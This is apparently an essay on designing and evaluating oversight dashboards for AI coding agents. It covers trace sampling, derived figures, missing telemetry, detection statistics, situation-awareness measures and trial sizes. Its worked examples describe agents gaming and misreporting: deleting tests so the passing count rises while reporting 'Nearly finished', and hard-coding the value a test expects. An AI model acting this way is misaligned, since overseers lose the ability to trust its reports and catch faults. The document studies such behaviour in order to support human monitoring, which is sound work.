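The sample has to include runs that no display has flagged, because a team that reads only flagged runs can't estimate how many bad runs were missed. Suppose automatic checks flag 50 of the 1,000 runs, and readers confirm a problem in 30 of them. The team then reads 60 of the other 950 runs and finds problems in three. That is 5 percent, which suggests that the checks missed about 48 bad runs, more than they found. The estimate is rough, and the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 130.

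The team could take half its sample from the longest tenth of its runs. A simple random sample would waste much of the readers' time on short runs, since half of the developers' requests in the TraceLab data took 38 seconds or less. To estimate how common a problem is, the team would then need to weight each group by its share of all runs. If 6 of 30 long runs are bad and none of 30 shorter ones are, the estimate for all runs is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0% = 2%. Dividing 6 by 60 would give 10%, five times too high.

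Reading and measuring also support each other, because a reader can find behavior that nobody knew to count. Once a reader finds an agent asking for permission after a deletion, a designer can write a rule that searches all 1,000 traces for the same sequence. The display can then track the count as a new derived quantity.

### Starting with the figure and ending at the record

These arguments favour a display that puts the derived figure first and says where it came from, with the underlying record one step away. For the run with the deleted tests, it might look like this at 10:30:

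| On the display | Source and time | A click opens |
|---|---|---|
| 41 tests passing, 1 more than at 10:00 | Separate test run, 10:29 | Both sets of results, with the newly passing test marked |
| 45 tests in the project, 5 fewer than at 10:00 | Test files, 10:29 | The diff for each deleted test |
| 20,000 tokens per minute over the last 10 minutes | Billing record, 10:30 | The model calls in those 10 minutes, largest first |
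| "Nearly finished" | Agent's message, 10:24 | The message and the steps on either side of it |

Each figure should link directly to its inputs rather than to the top of the log. An overseer who has to scroll through half an hour of trace to find five deletions may well give up. Links from the trace back to the figures are also useful, so that someone reading the trace can see which figures a step affected.

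Some inputs should be visible without a click. Bijsterbosch describes a study of a simulated coal-fired power station with 402 variables. People detected sensor faults faster when related information was placed close together, and diagnosed them better when it appeared at the same time. The two test counts therefore belong side by side, while the list of model calls can go behind a link. Smallman and Cook's Trendicons follow the same order, showing a symbol first and letting people zoom in to the trend beneath it.

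The display also needs to show when data are missing. Suppose the agent uses 20,000 tokens per minute, but its billing record stops updating at 10:22. At 10:30, the ten-minute window contains only two minutes of data. If the display divides those 40,000 tokens by ten, the rate appears to have dropped to 4,000 per minute. The display should instead show "20,000 per minute at 10:22, no data since". It should likewise make "0 errors" look different from "no error data".

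Telemetry, the stream of measurements that software sends to monitoring systems, often doesn't show why a record is missing. Gosmar and colleagues point out that nothing may have happened, the system may have kept only a sample of its records, or the agent may have stopped running. They also note that measurements sent at fixed intervals can miss a state that lasts only a few seconds. They propose requiring agents to report every change of state in numbered messages. If messages 118 and 119 arrive, followed by 123, the display can show that three are missing.

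The same proposal keeps prompts and replies out of the status messages so that the status server doesn't hold a second copy of sensitive material. This protects privacy, but a dashboard that uses only those messages can't show the trace. Designers need to store the trace elsewhere, link it to the run, and give overseers permission to read it. They also need to keep it long enough. If a team deletes traces after a week but keeps its graphs for a year, most of the links on those graphs will be broken.

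A display should sometimes show the raw record first. An overseer who approves a command before it runs needs to see the exact command, because the summary "Delete old temporary files, low risk" could describe a command that deletes the wrong folder. The same is true of the text of an email or the amount of a payment. These are short enough to read in full, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. The raw record should also come first when the team has no experience with a kind of task, since nobody yet knows which figures matter.

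A link to the raw record is of little use to overseers who have forgotten how to read it. *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2005) used a simulated control panel to study how trained people respond when an instrument fails and another could replace it. It found that they adapted less well than they could have. Overseers who rely on a dashboard every day may have the same difficulty when one of its figures is wrong. Reading a few traces each week gives them practice at working without the dashboard.

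## Testing a display before relying on it

A display that puts a derived figure first and the record one click away needs testing, even though the design is reasonable. Instant replay was also a reasonable design, but it slowed people down in the naval experiments. Langer and colleagues call evaluation crucial, because designers can only make oversight effective by measuring how well a version works and improving it. They suggest counting the wrong outputs that people detect and override, checking whether people follow the oversight procedure, and tracking long-term results. They also discuss comparing different interfaces.

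Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act cover human oversight of high-risk systems. But Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who gave the seminar's talk on the law, noted that the Act contains few technical specifications and leaves developers to work out suitable measures.

### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because a display can improve each of these while making something else worse.

| Measure | What it misses |
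|---|---|
| Share of planted problems detected | Good work that people reject |
| Time to detect | Problems that nobody detects |
| False alarms | The cost of each one, which could be a glance or a ruined run |
| Correctness of the final decision | Right decisions made for the wrong reason |
| Confidence when wrong | How often people are wrong |
| Workload | Whether people are still checking |

Suppose overseers using display A reject 80 percent of bad runs and 10 percent of good ones. With display B, they reject 90 percent of bad runs and 30 percent of good ones. If 50 of a team's 1,000 monthly runs are bad, overseers using B reject five more bad runs each month (45 instead of 40), but also 190 more good ones (285 instead of 95).

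A standard way to separate skill from suspicion is to calculate

*d′* = z(share of bad runs rejected) − z(share of good runs rejected)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. This gives 2.1 for A and 1.8 for B, so people told good runs from bad ones better with A and were simply more suspicious with B. B could still be the right choice if a missed fault costs far more than a needless rejection.

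Average detection times can also mislead. Suppose ten people use each of two displays. With the first, five people find the fault after two minutes and the others never find it. With the second, five find it after two minutes and the other five after six. The average among those who found it is two minutes for the first display and four for the second, so the display that helped everyone looks slower. Reporting how many people had found the fault after two, five and ten minutes is better. Timing should start when the fault occurs in the run, so that the detection time includes any delay from smoothing.

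Testers need to agree in advance on what counts as wrong so that they can score the final decision. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, three results were incomplete but reasonable, and one participant noticed an error and accepted it. Testers should also ask people to point to the problem, since someone may reject a faulty run only because they dislike the style of the code.

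Users' confidence is worth recording for both right and wrong decisions, because the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people as confident in their mistakes as in their correct approvals.

Evaluators usually measure workload with a questionnaire, and the answers depend on more than the display. In *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, edited by Garland and Endsley (1995), Gary Reid describes someone who reported a much higher workload for the same laboratory task on a Monday than on the previous Friday, after spending the weekend ill in bed. A low rating is also ambiguous, because people may find a display easy to use when they have stopped checking the agent's work.

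### Stopping the run to ask questions

Researchers often want to know what people understood, as well as what they did. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley developed in the 1980s. Researchers freeze a simulation at a random moment, blank the screens, ask people about the situation and compare their answers with the simulation's records. For the agent with 50 tests to fix, they could ask one question for each level of situation awareness:

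- How many tests are passing? (perception)
- Is the agent fixing tests faster or slower than it was half an hour ago? (comprehension)
- Will it finish before its budget runs out? (projection)

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, lists the usual rules. People should have three to five practice trials. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into a trial, and later freezes should be three to six minutes apart. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Researchers should score the three levels of situation awareness separately.

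Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier, but the review concludes that such ratings mainly reflect confidence. People who did well at the task may also rate their awareness higher afterwards, regardless of what they knew at the time.

The main evidence for SAGAT comes from its inventor. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) found that SAGAT detected a difference that researchers expected, such as one between two systems, in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used the method as intended. Studies that find no difference are less likely to be published, so both figures are probably somewhat high.

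The freezes could change how people behave. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew a total of 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions they knew there would be no freeze, in another third they expected one that never came, and in the rest they expected one and got it. Their performance didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Endsley's later review found no harm to performance or workload in any of 11 studies, although critics cite an experiment in which freezes did make performance worse. This concern matters little for recorded runs, which researchers can pause without affecting the agent.

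Memory is a bigger problem. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, object that people can act on information they can't recall a moment later. In the experiment they used, 86 students watched 90-second videos of six dials and had to draw where every pointer had been after each one. They put 57.7 percent of the pointers on the correct side of the line, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

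These scores were also poor predictors of how well students did the task. Their correlation with the share of crossings a student caught was 0.20, so they accounted for about 4 percent of the variation between students (0.20²). A measure of whether students were looking at the right dial at the right time had a correlation of 0.78 and accounted for about 61 percent.

The comparison favours eye tracking because the researchers measured gaze at the same moments as the key presses. The pointers also moved at random, so the students had nothing meaningful to remember, and de Winter and colleagues accept that people would probably recall more in a realistic task. Gaze is an imperfect measure too, because students failed to press the key 39 percent of the time even when they looked at a dial as its pointer crossed the line.

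A good display can lower SAGAT scores, and this is the objection that matters most for derived quantities. De Winter and colleagues describe a study of teams planning together by voice alone, with video or with a data link. Scores fell as the technology improved, apparently because people no longer had to remember information that the equipment stored for them. Likewise, an overseer whose display shows "1 more test passing than at 10:00" has no reason to memorise the earlier count. When the screen is blanked, they might do worse than someone who had to remember both counts.

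Researchers can avoid this by leaving the display on and timing the answers, as in the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). But SPAM detected expected differences in only 64 percent of studies, and six of 15 studies found that it harmed performance or increased workload. Researchers could pause a recorded run and leave the display visible, which would remove some of the time pressure.

Even an accurate measure of awareness may not predict performance well. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticises Endsley's review for giving a paper the full score if at least one correlation between awareness and performance was significant, and for leaving non-significant correlations out of its averages. The correlations the review kept averaged 0.46, while Bakdash and colleagues got an average of 0.29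 using all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers.

The scoring was also too lenient. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, the median in these papers, a single test has a 41 percent chance of being significant. A paper with three independent tests has a 79 percent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.59³).

Endsley reasonably argued that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. Knowing an aircraft's fuel level, for instance, may not help a pilot aim. But researchers need to decide which kinds of awareness are relevant to which measures before they see the results.

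Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) later combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, describes the relationship as moderate. These correlations don't directly show what happens when a new display improves awareness, but they make it unsafe to assume that performance will improve too. SAGAT questions can help explain why people missed a fault, but testers have to plant faults and count the misses to find out whether a new display reduces them.

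### How many trials a test needs

Suppose people detect 60 percent of planted faults with the old display, and a new one would raise that to 80 percent. A test needs enough trials to distinguish this improvement from luck. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real one (the power). The bell curve values for these choices are 1.96 and 0.84. With an average detection rate of 0.7, the number of trials for each display is

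n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 81.1

which rounds up to 82. Only runs with a planted fault count towards this number, so a test in which half the runs are good needs 164 per display. Smaller improvements take far more trials. Detecting a rise from 60 to 70 percent would take 356 faulty runs per display.

Many tests of agent displays are much smaller than this. The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 judgements of wrong answers for each display. A test of that size would detect a rise in accuracy from 60 to 80 percent only about a third of the time. The study found no clear gain in accuracy, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

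The formula assumes that every trial is independent, which is false if one person supplies several. A careful person will tend to do well on all of them. If each person judges *m* faulty runs, the number of trials has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between one person's results, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical).

| Faulty runs per person | ρ | Trials needed per display | People needed per display |
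|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 82 | 82 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 140 | 18 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 255 | 32 |

Asking each person for several judgements still greatly reduces the number of people researchers need to recruit. If each person uses both displays, the test can be smaller still, because researchers can compare the same person's results on each. But people may carry habits from one display to the other, so half should start with one display and half with the other.

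The runs can be unrepresentative too. Having a hundred people judge the same two faulty runs would show only which display works better for those two runs. A test needs a variety of runs, and each run should appear with every display.

### When most alerts are false

Faults are usually much rarer in real work than in a test, and this can make a good alert almost useless. Suppose one interval in 200 contains a problem, and an alert catches 90 percent of problems but also fires on 5 percent of normal intervals. In 20,000 intervals, there are 100 problems and 19,900 normal intervals:

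| | Intervals | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 19,900 | 995 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,085 |

The alert is right in 90 of 1,085 cases, or about 8 percent of the time. An overseer who checks ten agents at five-minute intervals over an eight-hour day would get roughly 48 false alerts and four real ones. After investigating a dozen false alerts in a morning, the overseer may well ignore the next alert.

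For half of its alarms to be correct, the alert could fire on only about one normal interval in 220, instead of one in 20. Raising the detection rate without reducing false alarms would barely help. Even if the alert caught every problem, only 9 percent of its alarms would be correct.

In a test where half the intervals contain a problem, the same alert would be right 95 percent of the time, and participants would learn to trust it. Testers should therefore report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, so that a team can repeat the calculation with its own frequency of problems. These rates still won't show how people behave when problems are rare, so at least one long session should contain only one or two faults, and participants should not be told how many to expect.

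### An experiment with recorded runs

Most of the experiments on derived displays changed several things at once, such as the layout, wording and information. A more direct test would show the same recorded runs in three ways. One version would show snapshots, with the trace behind them. Another would show only derived quantities, including deltas, rates, deviations and a change log. The third would show both, with a link from each figure to its source. The layout should otherwise stay as similar as possible.

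Each participant would play an overseer returning after half an hour away. They would decide whether to let the agent continue, point to any problem they found, and rate their confidence. Some trials would have a three-minute limit and others would have none. In some trials, participants would also answer questions from another agent, because the change table that Vallières and colleagues tested helped only people who had nothing else to do.

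The planted faults should include some that favour each display:

| Fault | Example | Display likely to do best |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | Each repair uses a few percent more tokens than the last | Derived quantities |
| Sudden jump | Spending goes from 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per minute because the agent is rereading the same files | Derived quantities |
| Stall | The agent repeats a failing command at a steady pace | Derived quantities, if they include progress or repetition |
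| Wrong result from a normal-looking process | The agent writes the refund amount that the test expects into the code instead of calculating it | Snapshots with the trace |
| Faulty input to a derived figure | Some model calls are missing from the billing record, so the spending rate looks low | Snapshots with the trace, or both |

The good runs should include some that look strange, such as a burst of spending while an agent reads a dozen files it needs. Otherwise people could score well by rejecting every run with an unusual number. Some of the faults should come from real failures, since inserted errors may be easier to find.

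Before recruiting participants, the researchers should check whether an expert with unlimited time can find each fault using each display. In the volume edited by Garland and Endsley, Charles Billings describes Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual situation awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness is the best a perfect observer could do with the information available, and actual awareness is what people have. If the expert can't find a fault using one of the displays, that display lacks the necessary information, and the researchers don't need 82 trials to show it. If the expert can find the fault but most participants can't, the problem is in the presentation or the training.

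The researchers should also include a few obvious faults. Reid argues that a measure "had better confirm the obvious" before anyone trusts it on harder questions. If participants don't notice that an agent has deleted the whole project, they probably aren't paying attention or don't understand the task.

Researchers need to report results separately for each kind of fault, because an overall average depends on the mix of faults they chose. Suppose people with derived quantities catch 80 percent of drifts, jumps and stalls but only 30 percent of wrong results and faulty inputs, while people with snapshots catch 50 and 60 percent. If the test has equal numbers of all five faults, people with derived quantities catch more faults overall, 60 percent compared with 54. But if four in five of a team's real faults are wrong results or faulty inputs, people with snapshots catch more, 58 percent compared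 with 40.

A team could then choose as follows:

- Derived quantities alone are the best choice if people catch more drifts, jumps and stalls with them, reject no more good runs, and still catch nearly as many wrong results and faulty inputs as they do with snapshots.
- Snapshots are the best choice if people catch more wrong results and faulty inputs with them and lose little on the other faults. They would also be the safer choice if derived quantities made people more confident in their mistakes.
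- The combined display is the best choice if people do about as well with it as with the better single display for every kind of fault, even with a time limit and a second task. If they manage this only without those pressures, the team should use the combined display for reviewing finished work and a simpler one for monitoring.

Such an experiment would need 410 faulty runs per display to compare two displays on each of the five faults, even if all the trials were independent. Showing that a second task removes a 20-point advantage takes about four times as many trials as showing a 20-point advantage overall. A smaller study could leave out the time limit or test only the two or three faults that worry a team most.

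Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of the improved checklist is close to this design, but it had no second task and didn't test rates or deltas. Its wrong answers also resembled the faults in only one row of the table.

A team without the money for an experiment can plant an occasional fault in its ordinary work, as long as someone keeps the faulty code from going live. If overseers catch 12 of the first 15 faults, the observed detection rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could be from 52 to 96 percent. That range is too wide to choose between two similar displays, but the three missed faults would give the designer something specific to fix.
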